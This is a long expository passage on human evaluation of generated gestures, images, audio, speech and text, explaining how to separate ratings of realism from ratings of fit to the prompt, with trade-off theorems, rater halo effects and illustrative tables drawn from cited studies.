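Scores for the same quality from different raters should correlate well, and here they do for human-likeness (0.65) but less so for appropriateness (0.40). Scores for different qualities from the same rater should correlate much less. Here they correlate at 0.55 and 0.50, so rater 1's appropriateness scores correlate more strongly with rater 1's human-likeness scores than with rater 2's appropriateness scores.

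When one rater judges human-likeness and the other judges appropriateness, the correlation is only 0.25. This is roughly the correlation due to the outputs and any bias that both raters share. The extra correlation when the same rater gives both scores probably comes from a halo effect within each rater. Severity can't explain it, because lowering all of a rater's scores by the same amount doesn't change any of these correlations.

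The matrix requires every rater to score the same outputs on both scales. It can also compare rating formats instead of raters. If an appropriateness slider measures fit, its scores for individual clips should agree better with results from mismatched pairs than with scores from a human-likeness slider. Xiao and colleagues analysed scores for summaries and found that human ratings partly mixed qualities that were supposed to be distinct.

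### Changing one quality and checking the other score

An experiment gives stronger evidence than correlations. The evaluator makes the four combinations suggested earlier for practice and has people rate them on both scales, with the sound on. Suppose these are the average scores:

| Clip | Human-likeness | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Original movement, own speech | 75 | 80 |
| Jerky movement, own speech | 45 | 68 |
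| Original movement, other speech | 72 | 55 |
| Jerky movement, other speech | 42 | 49 |

Making the movement jerky lowers human-likeness by 30 points. It also lowers the fit score by 12 points with the right speech and 6 with the wrong speech, or 9 on average. In this example, fit drops by about 3 points for every 10-point drop in human-likeness. The reverse effect is weaker, since swapping the speech lowers fit by 22 points on average but human-likeness by only 3.

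The difference between right and wrong speech also shrinks, from 25 points to 19. This suggests that jerkiness makes raters less generous and also makes the fit harder to see.

The evaluator needs clips whose human-likeness can be edited without changing their appropriateness, or the reverse. The evaluator also needs enough raters for each to see only one version of a clip, because people who see both can easily guess what the experiment is about.

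*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* uses existing translations to run a similar test on automatic metrics. It compares translations of the same sentence that have the same fluency penalty but different adequacy penalties, and then does the reverse. One of the metrics, FluencyX, was trained only on fluency errors and doesn't use the source text. On a standardised scale, its score still changed more with adequacy (0.20) than with fluency (0.15). FluencyX can't detect a mistranslation directly, so its score may depend on features that often accompany one. Another possibility is that translations with the same fluency penalty still differ in fluency, a problem that editing a single translation would avoid.

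### Fitting general recognition theory

The experiment with jerky clips can't fully show whether viewers perceive the timing as worse or just apply a stricter standard. An evaluator with suitable data can use general recognition theory to distinguish the two.

In the usual task, participants see each of the four kinds of clip many times and say which kind each clip is. Each person's answers form a four-by-four table of the clip's actual kind against the kind they named.

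The analysis relies on the mistakes in this table, so Soto and colleagues advise leaving out people who are nearly always right, people who are only guessing, and everyone's early practice trials. If the task is too easy, the experimenter can make the stimuli more alike or show them more briefly.

In their worked example, a participant sees each of four faces 250 times. With ten-second clips, 1,000 trials would take almost three hours to watch. Even then, one person's table has too few numbers to test decisional separability, so models of a single person have to assume it. GRT-wIND, the group model Soto and colleagues recommend, instead assumes that people perceive the stimuli the same way but differ in their decision bounds and in how much attention they pay to each quality.

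That assumption is more plausible for simple pictures than for gestures, because one viewer may understand a movement that another misses. People who see the same few clips hundreds of times may also learn to recognise each clip by an irrelevant detail. The method could work well for research on very short gestures, such as single beats, but it would be a poor use of a contest's budget.

### What the trade-off theorems prove

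Even if raters separate the two qualities perfectly, a system may be unable to maximise both. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved a result of this kind for programs that restore damaged pictures. They define distortion as the average difference between a restored picture and its original. Perceptual quality depends on how closely the restored pictures as a whole resemble natural pictures, whether or not each one matches its original.

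Let $X$ be the original, $\hat X$ the restored picture, $\Delta$ a measure of the difference between them, and $d$ a distance between probability distributions. The best realism possible with an average distortion of at most $D$ is

$$P(D) = \min d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D$$

where a lower $P$ means more realistic pictures. The theorem says that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ rises. For most common distances the curve is also convex, so a gain on one axis costs most on the other when a program is already near either extreme.

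Almost by definition, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ increases, because permitting more distortion can't remove any options. More surprisingly, minimising distortion doesn't generally produce realistic pictures, whichever measure of distortion the developer uses. This result holds only when the damage to the picture loses information, so that no program could recover the original exactly.

For example, suppose a pixel was either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability, and the damage destroyed all trace of it. Guessing grey (0.5) gives the smallest average squared error, 0.25, but no original pixel was grey. Choosing black or white at random gives a realistic mix of pixels, but the guess is wrong half the time, so the average squared error rises to 0.5. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than doubling the smallest achievable average squared error.

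They also compared 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold, using automatic measures of distortion and realism. No program had both the lowest distortion and the highest realism. Among the programs closest to the limit, more realistic pictures had more distortion.

How much error a realism requirement adds depends on how strictly one defines realism. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, review related results for compressed data. For a normally distributed signal stored at one bit per sample, their formulas give 7% more squared error if each sample has to look realistic only on its own. If the whole sequence has to look realistic, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, the squared error doubles.

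These theorems are about distortion, which measures resemblance to one particular original, so they don't prove that human-likeness and appropriateness must trade off in general. Many pictures can suit the prompt "an elephant", and people can make pictures that are both realistic and suitable. The gesture model Seamless matched motion capture on both human-likeness and appropriateness. A trade-off is more likely when the input requires one exact output, or something that people wouldn't normally produce.

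### The trade-off in translation

Translators sometimes have to choose between keeping information and sounding natural. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" loses this information, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) use this example in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, which extends Blau and Michaeli's theory to translation.

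A translation system's accuracy can be measured against the source, a human translation or both. Its naturalness is how closely its output as a whole resembles ordinary text in the target language. Under these definitions, the best possible accuracy provably can't rise as the required naturalness rises. For suitable distance measures, the curve relating the two is concave.

A real trade-off requires a standard of naturalness that is independent of the translation data. If the standard were the most accurate system's output, that system would be perfectly natural by definition. The result applies to a system's output as a whole, so an individual sentence can still have a translation that is both fully accurate and fully natural.

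Flamich and colleagues then looked at systems in the 2024 translation contest. Among the weaker ones, adequacy and fluency rose together, but among the best, higher adequacy tended to come with lower fluency. This trade-off was clearest for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. An entry from the company Unbabel led on automatic metrics and scored well for adequacy, but less well for fluency. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to Unbabel optimising the system for COMET, which the researchers class as an accuracy metric.

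The pattern among the best systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because if no leading system beats another on both axes, a system that scores higher on one must score lower on the other, whether or not a theorem requires it. The human scores also can't show how close the systems are to the theoretical limit. Flamich and colleagues estimated that limit for automatic metrics by generating 1,024 translations of each sentence and selecting the best for different balances of accuracy and naturalness.

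### How one score favours an axis

Each year the translation workshop also compares automatic metrics by how well they reproduce a human ranking of systems. That ranking uses total error penalties, which combine adequacy and fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* examined five sets of results from 2023 and 2024, in which adequacy and fluency scores ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs differently.

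When adequacy and fluency disagreed, the total usually agreed with adequacy. The systems differed more in adequacy, with an average variance of 0.36 against 0.12 for fluency. The total ranked pairs of systems in the same order as adequacy 96% of the time, and as fluency 76% of the time. A metric that follows adequacy therefore has an advantage when metrics are compared against the total.

To balance adequacy and fluency, the researchers built imaginary systems from real translations. One system contained the most adequate translation of each sentence, another contained the next most adequate, and so on. They built a similar series for fluency. With the real systems, the metric CometKiwi 22 XXL ranked first out of 13 and a version of MetricX ranked seventh. With the imaginary systems, CometKiwi fell to seventh and MetricX rose to third.

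Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that these imaginary systems don't behave like real ones. Nobody knows the true mix of translation systems either, so it is hard to say which balance is unbiased. They propose making the balance an explicit setting:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of adequacy}}{\text{variance of adequacy} + \text{variance of fluency}}$$

The average variances above give a $\beta$ of 0.75. To get a different value, Shayegh and Kazemi weight some real systems more than others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible.

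Averaging human-likeness and appropriateness with equal weights gives more influence to whichever score varies more between systems. If systems' human-likeness scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and their appropriateness scores have one of 5, human-likeness contributes nine times as much variance to the average, so the ranking mostly reflects human-likeness. Standardising the scores gives them the same spread, but a system's result then depends on which other systems were evaluated.

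Even the same annotators can produce different winners. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists assess English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The linguists marked errors and scored accuracy and fluency separately. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translation, compared with 34 seconds in the original contest, and found about seven times as many errors.

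Averaging the linguists' accuracy and fluency scores puts the human translation just ahead of the best system, Dubformer (83.94 to 83.87). Adding up the penalties for marked errors instead puts Dubformer first, Claude 3.5 second and the human translation third. The separate scores help explain why the rankings differ. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than the human translations but still less fluent.

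### The case for one overall score

People choose whole outputs. Someone choosing a film narrator can't combine the realism of one voice with the phrasing of another. A company that can release only one system needs a ranking, and two separate scores don't provide one if each system scores higher on a different measure. An overall preference can also capture things that a weighted average misses, such as how little use a perfectly lifelike voice is if it reads the wrong sentence.

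These are good reasons to collect an overall preference, but not to discard the separate scores. An evaluator can turn two scores and a chosen weight into a ranking, but can't recover the scores from the ranking. Different uses also need different weights. Lim and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more in legal texts, while fluency may matter more in informal conversation.

It helps to report the weight at which the winner changes. Suppose system A scores 75 for human-likeness and 60 for appropriateness, and system B scores 65 and 68. If human-likeness has weight $w$, the systems tie when

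$$10w = 8(1-w), \qquad w = 0.44$$

A is the better choice for anyone who gives human-likeness more than 44% of the weight. A reader whose weight is far from that, such as 20% or 80%, doesn't need a more exact figure.

In *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation* (2026), three raters scored adequacy and fluency separately, then chose the better translation overall. If one translation was better on both, they were to choose it. Otherwise, they chose the one that seemed more competent as a whole. In one translation direction, the new method gained 0.50 points for adequacy and 0.11 for fluency, though the fluency gain was not significant. The separate scores show that the improvement was mainly in adequacy, which readers could not have learned from the overall preference alone.

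### A model table and plot

This example reports invented results for four gesture systems and recordings of real people. Viewers judged human-likeness from clips without sound. For fit, they chose between a clip with the right speech and one with the wrong speech, so 50% is chance. Overall preference is how often viewers preferred each system to the other three when they saw complete clips with sound. The ranges are 95% intervals.

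| Source | Human-likeness, 0–100 | Fit: right speech preferred | Ties in fit test | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings (H) | 74 (71–77) | 74% (71–77) | 14% | – |
| System A | 70 (67–73) | 52% (49–55) | 31% | 55% |
| System B | 61 (58–64) | 62% (59–65) | 22% | 62% |
| System C | 50 (47–53) | 56% (53–59) | 26% | 45% |
| System D | 42 (39–45) | 64% (61–67) | 20% | 38% |

```
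 Fit (%)
  74 |                                    H
  72 |
  70 |
  68 |
  66 |
  64 |    D
  62 |                       B
  60 |
  58 |
  56 |            C
  54 |
  52 |                                A
  50 +--+---------+---------+---------+---------+
       40        50        60        70        80
                  Human-likeness
```

A published plot should also show the intervals as bars, and its notes should include the exact questions, the number of raters, and the correlations between the two axes across systems and across inputs.

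Blau and Michaeli say that one program dominates another if it is better on both axes. B dominates C, so nobody who cares only about these two qualities has a reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and viewers' overall preference for B helps someone who has to choose between them. D has the highest fit score, but its lead over B is within the margin of error and its movement looks much less human than B's.

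The human recordings score higher than every system on both human-likeness and appropriateness. These results give no evidence that A would have to look less human to fit the speech better.

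## Rating images, video and sound

Realism probably influences ratings of fit less for pictures than for gestures, because it is usually easier to see when a picture doesn't match its prompt. Many studies lose part of this advantage by showing raters the prompt while they judge realism, or by asking a single question about both realism and fit.

### Showing or hiding the prompt

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind the image generator DALL-E 2, describes two tests. In the first, people saw two images without a caption and chose the more photorealistic one. In the second, they also saw the caption and chose the image that matched it better. The images in the second test could still differ in realism, which could have given the more realistic one an advantage.

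*SCALE* (2026) reports a study in which 20 people each saw 15 prompts, each with two images, and voted for the image they preferred overall. The instructions were to consider how well each image matched the prompt, its visual quality and its photorealism. The 300 votes show which system people preferred, but not which of the three qualities led to their choices.

*Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) uses separate questionnaires for photorealism, image quality and match to the text. It also includes real photographs to show how high they score on the same questions.

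Hiding the prompt works better for photographs than for other pictures. If the prompt asks for a whale floating over a city, a rater who hasn't seen the prompt may call a perfect result unrealistic. An evaluator can tell raters to expect a photograph, a cartoon or an oil painting without revealing what it should show. For a cartoon, the evaluator could ask how much it looks like a person drew it.

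### ImagenWorld

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of images from 14 models, the newest of them from 2025. The benchmark covers three generation tasks and three editing tasks. Every task has a written instruction, and some also have an image to edit or reference images. The pictures are of six kinds: artworks, photorealistic images, information graphics, textual graphics, computer graphics and screenshots. There are 100 examples for each combination of task and kind, 3,600 in total.

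Raters scored every image from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a 1 | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | The image has nothing to do with the prompt | It follows the whole prompt |
| Aesthetic quality | It is ugly, confusing or hard to read | It looks polished |
| Content coherence | Its parts contradict one another | Everything in it makes sense together |
| Artifacts | Distortions ruin it | It has no visible distortions |

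Prompt relevance is the same as appropriateness, but none of the other three criteria quite matches human-likeness. The artifacts criterion comes closest, since it covers extra limbs, unnatural eyes and garbled lettering, but an image can be free of all these and still look obviously computer-made. Coherence fits neither judgement, since a chart titled "growth" that shows falling values is wrong whatever the prompt asked for.

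The 22 raters were mostly graduate students. Three of them rated each image, spending 30 to 90 seconds on it, and no rater did more than 200 images a week. Raters read the prompt first and then gave all four scores on one screen, a layout that allows a halo effect.

They also had to justify any score below 5, either by ticking a faulty object or region or by writing a short explanation. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the objects that the image should contain. Having to identify a fault may discourage people from using the relevance score to complain about ugly colours, but it could also inflate the scores, because giving a 5 takes less work.

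Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each rater with the average of the other two. They also had Gemini score the images on the same criteria and compared its scores with people's in the same way. "Same order" in the table is the percentage of image pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order, so 50% is chance. The last column shows how far Gemini's scores were above or below people's on a scale from 0 to 1.

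| Criterion | Correlation, person | Correlation, Gemini | Same order, person | Same order, Gemini | Gemini's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | 77% | 79% | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | 73% | 76% | −0.01 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | 71% | 74% | −0.05 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% | 75% | +0.06 |

Raters agreed most about relevance, which fits the idea that it is fairly easy to see whether an output matches its prompt. Gemini agreed with the raters slightly more than they agreed with one another, except about artifacts, where it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text. However, one person's scores contain a good deal of random error, so doing as well as one person is a modest standard.

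Across the ten models that generated images from text alone, the paper's average scores for relevance and artifacts have a correlation of 0.97. Better models do better on both, so this correlation is little evidence for or against a halo effect. For the eight models that edited an image according to a written instruction, the correlation is 0.87. The two scores can differ in editing because a model that returns the original photograph unchanged produces a clean picture without following the instruction. Flux.1 Kontext, for example, scored 0.76 for artifacts, close to GPT-Image-1's 0.79, but only 0.52 for relevance, where GPT-Image-1 scored 0.77.

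Relevance scores also varied more across tasks than artifact scores did. Average relevance was 0.72 for generation from text and 0.46 for editing, while average artifact scores differed by at most 0.11 between tasks. Some of the models differed between tasks, but a strong halo effect would probably have produced a larger difference in the artifact scores.

### Datasets with both scores

Several research groups have published separate scores for quality and prompt match, mainly to train programs that predict human ratings. In *AGIQA-3K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected both scores for 2,982 images from six models. Twenty-one students saw each image beside its prompt while rating it on two sliders from 0 to 5, one for perception and one for alignment with the prompt. The perception slider covered blur, generation errors and attractiveness as well as whether the picture looked fake,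 so realism was only part of that score.

*AIGCIQA2023* (2023) gives each of 2,400 images three scores: quality, authenticity and correspondence with the text. *PKU-I2IQA* (2023) uses the same three scores for images generated from other images. It defines quality as clarity, colour, detail and general appeal, and authenticity as whether the picture looks real and whether people can tell that AI made it. Authenticity is the closest of these scores to human-likeness. *AGHI-QA* (2025) focuses on generated pictures of people and scores them for perceptual quality and match to the text.

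*Q-Eval-100K* (Zhang, Kou and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these collections, which has 60,000 images and 40,000 videos, with 960,000 ratings from more than 200 people. Each training item has at least three ratings on each axis, and each test item has at least twelve. The paper doesn't say whether raters saw the prompt while judging quality.

To control the quality of the ratings, experts first discussed and scored 5,000 items. Zhang and colleagues accepted a batch of ratings only if its rank correlation with the experts' scores was above 0.8. This catches careless raters, but it also favours people who share the experts' tastes. If a picture's attractiveness raised the experts' scores for prompt match, it probably raised the accepted raters' scores too.

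Zhang and colleagues found lower scores for visual quality than for alignment, in both images and videos, and concluded that developers had neglected quality. The comparison is doubtful because a 3 for quality and a 3 for alignment don't measure the same thing. In ImagenWorld, images generated from text scored higher on average for aesthetic quality (0.79) than for relevance (0.72). Harder prompts or stricter labels could easily reverse the difference again.

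Video also broadens both questions. Zhang and colleagues count consistency from frame to frame as part of visual quality, and their prompts include actions and interactions. If a prompt asks for two people shaking hands in an office, a video can show the right people and room but still fail to match the prompt because they don't shake hands.

Newer datasets include EvalMi-50K, which has perception and correspondence scores for 50,400 images from 24 models. Chen, Lin and Mai (2026) use it and four other datasets in *Bridging Adversarial and Collaborative Learning for AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment*. They argue that the two scores reinforce each other for some prompts and conflict for others. Reinforcement appears when the prompt contains words about quality. If someone asks for a "hyper detailed" factory, a blurred factory matches the prompt less well, so part of the correlation between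 the scores comes from the prompt and not from a halo effect. Chen and colleagues illustrate both patterns with selected sets of images, which can't show how common each pattern is.

In *TIQA* (2026), people scored images containing text for overall quality and for how well the lettering came out. Ten generators each made five images for each of 30 prompts. Across all 1,500 images, the two scores had a rank correlation of about 0.78. The correlation was nearly perfect between generators and also strong among images that the same generator made for the same prompt. Good lettering is part of overall quality and isn't the same as matching the prompt, so one would expect a lower correlation between realism and prompt match.

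The same analysis is possible with AGIQA-3K. *APEX* (2026) counts ten generator settings in the dataset, with 290 to 300 images each. The dataset uses about 300 prompts, so each prompt should have about ten images. Any correlation left after removing differences between settings and between prompts could still partly reflect a halo effect shared by all the raters.

### Turning up the guidance

Many image generators have a setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. These generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. With classifier-free guidance, the model estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

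$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x) + s\,[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished picture, $\epsilon$ is the estimated noise and $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 1 the model uses 0.3, the ordinary estimate, and at a scale of 3 it uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The setting corresponds roughly to the two terms that Bayes' rule gave for human-likeness and appropriateness. Guidance makes the model look for pictures with a high value of

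$$\log p(x) + s \log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

so a higher scale gives more weight to the prompt and relatively less to how probable the picture is by itself. (The correspondence is only rough because the model applies guidance to noisy pictures at every step, and not just to the finished one.)

In the experiments in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), strong guidance made the pictures less varied but made each one a clearer example of its category. Fréchet inception distance, which compares a whole batch with real pictures, was best with very little guidance, at scales of 1.1 to 1.3 in the notation above. The inception score, which rewards pictures that a classifier can identify confidently, was best at scales of 5 or more. These results suggest that the effect of guidance is more complicated than a better match at the expense of realism.

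A rater who sees one picture at a time can't tell when the pictures in a batch look much the same. More guidance can make individual pictures look better to people while making the batch less like real photographs. The DALL-E 2 researchers therefore had people compare whole grids of pictures for diversity.

*GLIDE* (2021) compares classifier-free guidance with a method that steers the picture towards a high score from CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text. Steering with CLIP raised the automatic score for prompt match much more, but human raters preferred classifier-free guidance for both photorealism and match to the caption. The paper attributes this to the CLIP method finding pictures that exploited flaws in the scoring model.

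For AGIQA-3K, Li and colleagues had people score images for perception (realism) and alignment (match to the prompt). They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 at its default guidance scale, at half that scale and at double. Doubling the scale clearly lowered the perception score. Halving it lowered both scores, alignment more than perception. Neither change raised either score, so there was no trade-off between the two at these settings.

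That result may partly reflect how the raters worked. They could see the prompt and gave both scores together, so harsh colours at the high setting could have lowered the alignment score too. Such a halo effect would hide a real gain in prompt match. Three settings are also too few to show where each quality peaks.

Other studies leave the question open. *Token-Shuffle* (2025) tested guidance scales from 1 to 11 and found that higher ones generally improved an automatic score for prompt match but could slightly worsen the picture's appearance. The developers chose 7.5 by weighing that score against example pictures. *AIGIQA-20K* (2024) has human ratings of 20,000 images generated at varied guidance scales, but it combines quality and prompt match in one score.

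A better test would generate images for each prompt at five or six guidance scales, starting from the same random noise each time. One group of raters would judge realism without seeing the prompt, and another would judge how well each image matches the prompt. Changing the guidance scale is less controlled than adding jerkiness to a recorded gesture, because it also changes what is in the picture. The test would still show whether realism and prompt match peak at different scales, which a developer needs to know to choose a setting.

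### Music and other sounds

Studies of text-to-audio systems, which turn descriptions such as "rain on a tin roof" into sound, often collect one score for overall quality and another for relevance to the description. Overall quality is an imprecise measure of realism, because a real recording of rain can be noisier than a synthetic one. Asking "How much does this sound like a real recording?" measures realism more directly, and raters can answer without seeing the description.

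*The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for programs that predict human ratings. One of its three tracks covers overall musical quality and match to the prompt. Music experts gave both scores to clips from 31 text-to-music systems, according to *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025). The experts judged how good the music was, which isn't quite the same as how human it sounded, because people also make bad music.

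Another track used four scales for speech, music and general audio: production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. None of these measures whether the sound matches its description. A perfect recording of a cat could score well on all four even if the prompt was for a dog.

*ASTAR-NTU solution to AudioMOS Challenge 2025 Track1* (Ritter-Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that won the music track. Its ranking of the systems correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.991 for musical impression and 0.952 for match to the text prompt. The second figure doesn't by itself show that the program can judge prompt match, because if the systems that made the best music also followed prompts best, a program could rank them well on both without using the prompt. Giving the program each clip with another clip's prompt would test this. Gain and colleagues did a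 similar test on a translation metric by replacing the source sentences.

### Speech that suits its context

Speech researchers sometimes use "naturalness" for both human-likeness and appropriateness. In *End-to-End Text-to-Speech Based on Latent Representation of Speaking Styles Using Spontaneous Dialogue* (2022), raters judged the naturalness of single utterances and of six-utterance dialogues. For the dialogues, naturalness included whether the speaking style suited the context. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) uses separate listening tests for naturalness and contextual suitability.

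Even a scale that is explicitly about context can also measure expressiveness. *PromptTTSD* (2026) gave raters the dialogue so far, the target sentence and one recording of it. A score of 1 meant the delivery strongly conflicted with the context. A 3 meant it was plausible but had noticeable mismatches or wasn't expressive enough, and a 5 required it to express the intended emotion convincingly. Under these labels, raters have to lower the fit score of a performance that suits the context but is slightly wooden.

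*How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that listeners considered accent when they rated naturalness, even though people with foreign accents are human. It proposes dividing naturalness into human-likeness and how well the speech matches what listeners expect in context. If an application calls for a Spanish accent, a voice without one would be less suitable, however human it sounded.

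Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, tested how much the relationship between human-likeness and appropriateness depends on what the voice is for. They used 30 sentences, each in a reference recording and in versions by five speech synthesisers. Each of 150 native English speakers heard every sentence once and rated how human-like it sounded and how convincing it was in each of five roles. Woszczyk and colleagues chose the word "convincing" over "appropriate" after a pilot study.

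| Role | Correlation with human-likeness |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.47 |
| Spontaneous speaker | 0.40 |
| Reader | 0.38 |
| Animated character | 0.08 |
| AI assistant | −0.44 |

Kokoro, a small synthesiser with a steady delivery, did well as a reader and an assistant despite sounding less human. Kyutai-TTS, trained on real conversations, was convincing as a spontaneous speaker but not as an assistant or an animated character.

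The wording of the question might explain the negative correlation. People may find a robotic voice convincing as an AI assistant because they have heard many robotic assistants, even if they would rather talk to one that sounds human. Asking "How well would this voice suit an assistant that you use every day?" could give a different result. The correlations also pool five synthesisers, so Kokoro and Kyutai-TTS may account for much of the pattern. A halo effect can't explain the negative correlation, because it would pull the two scores towards each other.

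Human recordings didn't always score well for human-likeness. Listeners gave lower scores to audiobook readings and animated characters' lines than to conversation. Woszczyk and colleagues suspect that a reader's Irish accent or mature voice lowered the audiobook scores, and that listeners penalised the animated characters' stylised delivery. Image raters could penalise a cartoon in the same way if nobody told them to expect one. The assistant role had no human recording, because its reference voice came from another synthesiser.

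### A near-miss test for prompts

Gesture researchers keep realism constant by showing one movement with two soundtracks. An evaluator could do the same with one picture and two prompts, but a random second prompt would be too easy to rule out. If the picture shows dogs on a beach and the wrong prompt describes a kitchen, almost any model will score close to 100%. The design proposed below therefore uses a wrong prompt that differs from the correct one in only one detail.

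| What changes | Prompt | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A red mug beside a laptop | A red bowl beside a laptop |
| Count | Three dogs on a beach | Four dogs on a beach |
| Relation | A cat under a chair | A cat on a chair |
| Order, for video or sound | A dog barks, then a door slams | A door slams, then a dog barks |

ImagenWorld's instructions to raters give a similar case as an example of a fault to mark down, in which the prompt asks for a comparison of apples and oranges but the picture compares apples and bananas. Here the rater would instead see the picture with both descriptions and choose the one that fits better, or answer "both" or "neither".

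The model should generate pictures from both prompts, with each prompt serving once as the match and once as the near miss. Otherwise, a model's default output can be mistaken for skill. A model that draws three dogs whenever a prompt asks for several would score 100% on pictures made from "three dogs" and 0% on pictures made from "four dogs". Its average of 50% correctly shows that the number in the prompt doesn't affect what it draws.

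"Both" and "neither" answers can each count as half, like ties in the gesture tests, but the evaluator should report them separately. If someone asks for three dogs and the model draws seven, "neither" is the right answer. Frequent "both" answers suggest that the two prompts don't exclude each other, as with "a dog beside a cat" and "a cat beside a dog".

It also makes sense to report objects, counts and relations separately, since an average would depend on how many of each the evaluator included. Photographs or drawings that people made for the same prompts would show how high scores can get in practice. Smeared pictures may still score lower, as jerky gestures can.

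The test measures only the detail that changes. A picture with the right number of dogs might be missing the beach the prompt asked for, so the evaluator needs either a near miss for every important part of the prompt or an additional, ordinary rating of how well the whole picture matches the prompt.

A test of whether synthetic speech is appropriate can use one recording and vary the question before it. For example, a synthesiser says "Anna ate the cake" in reply to "Who ate the cake?", and listeners choose whether the recording better answers that question or "What did Anna eat?" Because the words answer both questions, listeners have only the stress to go on.

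## Rating written text

An evaluator can hide less from raters of written text than from raters of gesture clips or pictures. Viewers can judge movement with the sound off, but raters can't judge how a paragraph reads without reading what it says. Withholding the question doesn't help much, because a reply such as "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" reveals it. A rater who thinks the capital is Blantyre may then mark the sentence down on human-likeness as well as appropriateness.

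Raters usually find it too easy to spot a reply paired with the wrong prompt. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowd workers some replies that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rated these lower than the other reply on the page over 97% of the time. Swapped replies therefore work well as an attention check, but they are of little use for measuring how well a system follows a prompt.

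Ratings of the swapped replies also showed a halo effect. Raters checked each reply for ten kinds of error, with instructions to count correct but irrelevant information as factually accurate. They still reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the swapped replies, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide a reply is bad and then expect to find errors in it. The effect didn't appear for repetition and refusals, which are easier to see.

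An evaluator would do better to change the style while keeping the content the same, or to insert errors while keeping the style the same.

### Changing the tone

Hosking and colleagues had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers, who were allowed to search the web, then looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the task.

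| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors in cautious answers at 57% of the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at only 9% of the researchers' rate. A developer relying only on the crowd workers would conclude that the assertive answers were the most accurate, when they were probably among the least accurate.

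In the experiment, the models wrote a new answer under each instruction, so the content varied too. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own ratings partly correct for this, but the researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction and knew what they were testing.

A newer experiment, *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), controls the content better. It gave a language model a note supporting a wrong answer and varied how firmly the note was worded. Assertive wording raised the model's error rate by 16 percentage points when the note gave no reason and by 27 when it gave one. People may react differently.

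Before running such a test with people, an evaluator can check that the two versions differ in tone. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people compared pairs of texts that expressed the same scientific claim and said which one communicated it more confidently. But such rewriting can change the claim itself, as when "coffee may lower the risk" becomes "coffee lowers the risk". If the evidence is weak, the cautious version is more accurate. An evaluator who wants to change only the style should therefore leave words like "may" alone.

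### Planting errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, then edited the answers where necessary. Some answers deliberately included minor factual errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers. Others included major ones, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. GPT-4 also imitated English learners who made spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

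Raters saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or called a tie. The 377 crowd workers judged all 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts judged 200. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, so they were experts in English more than in the subjects. The table gives Elo ratings.

| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
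|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
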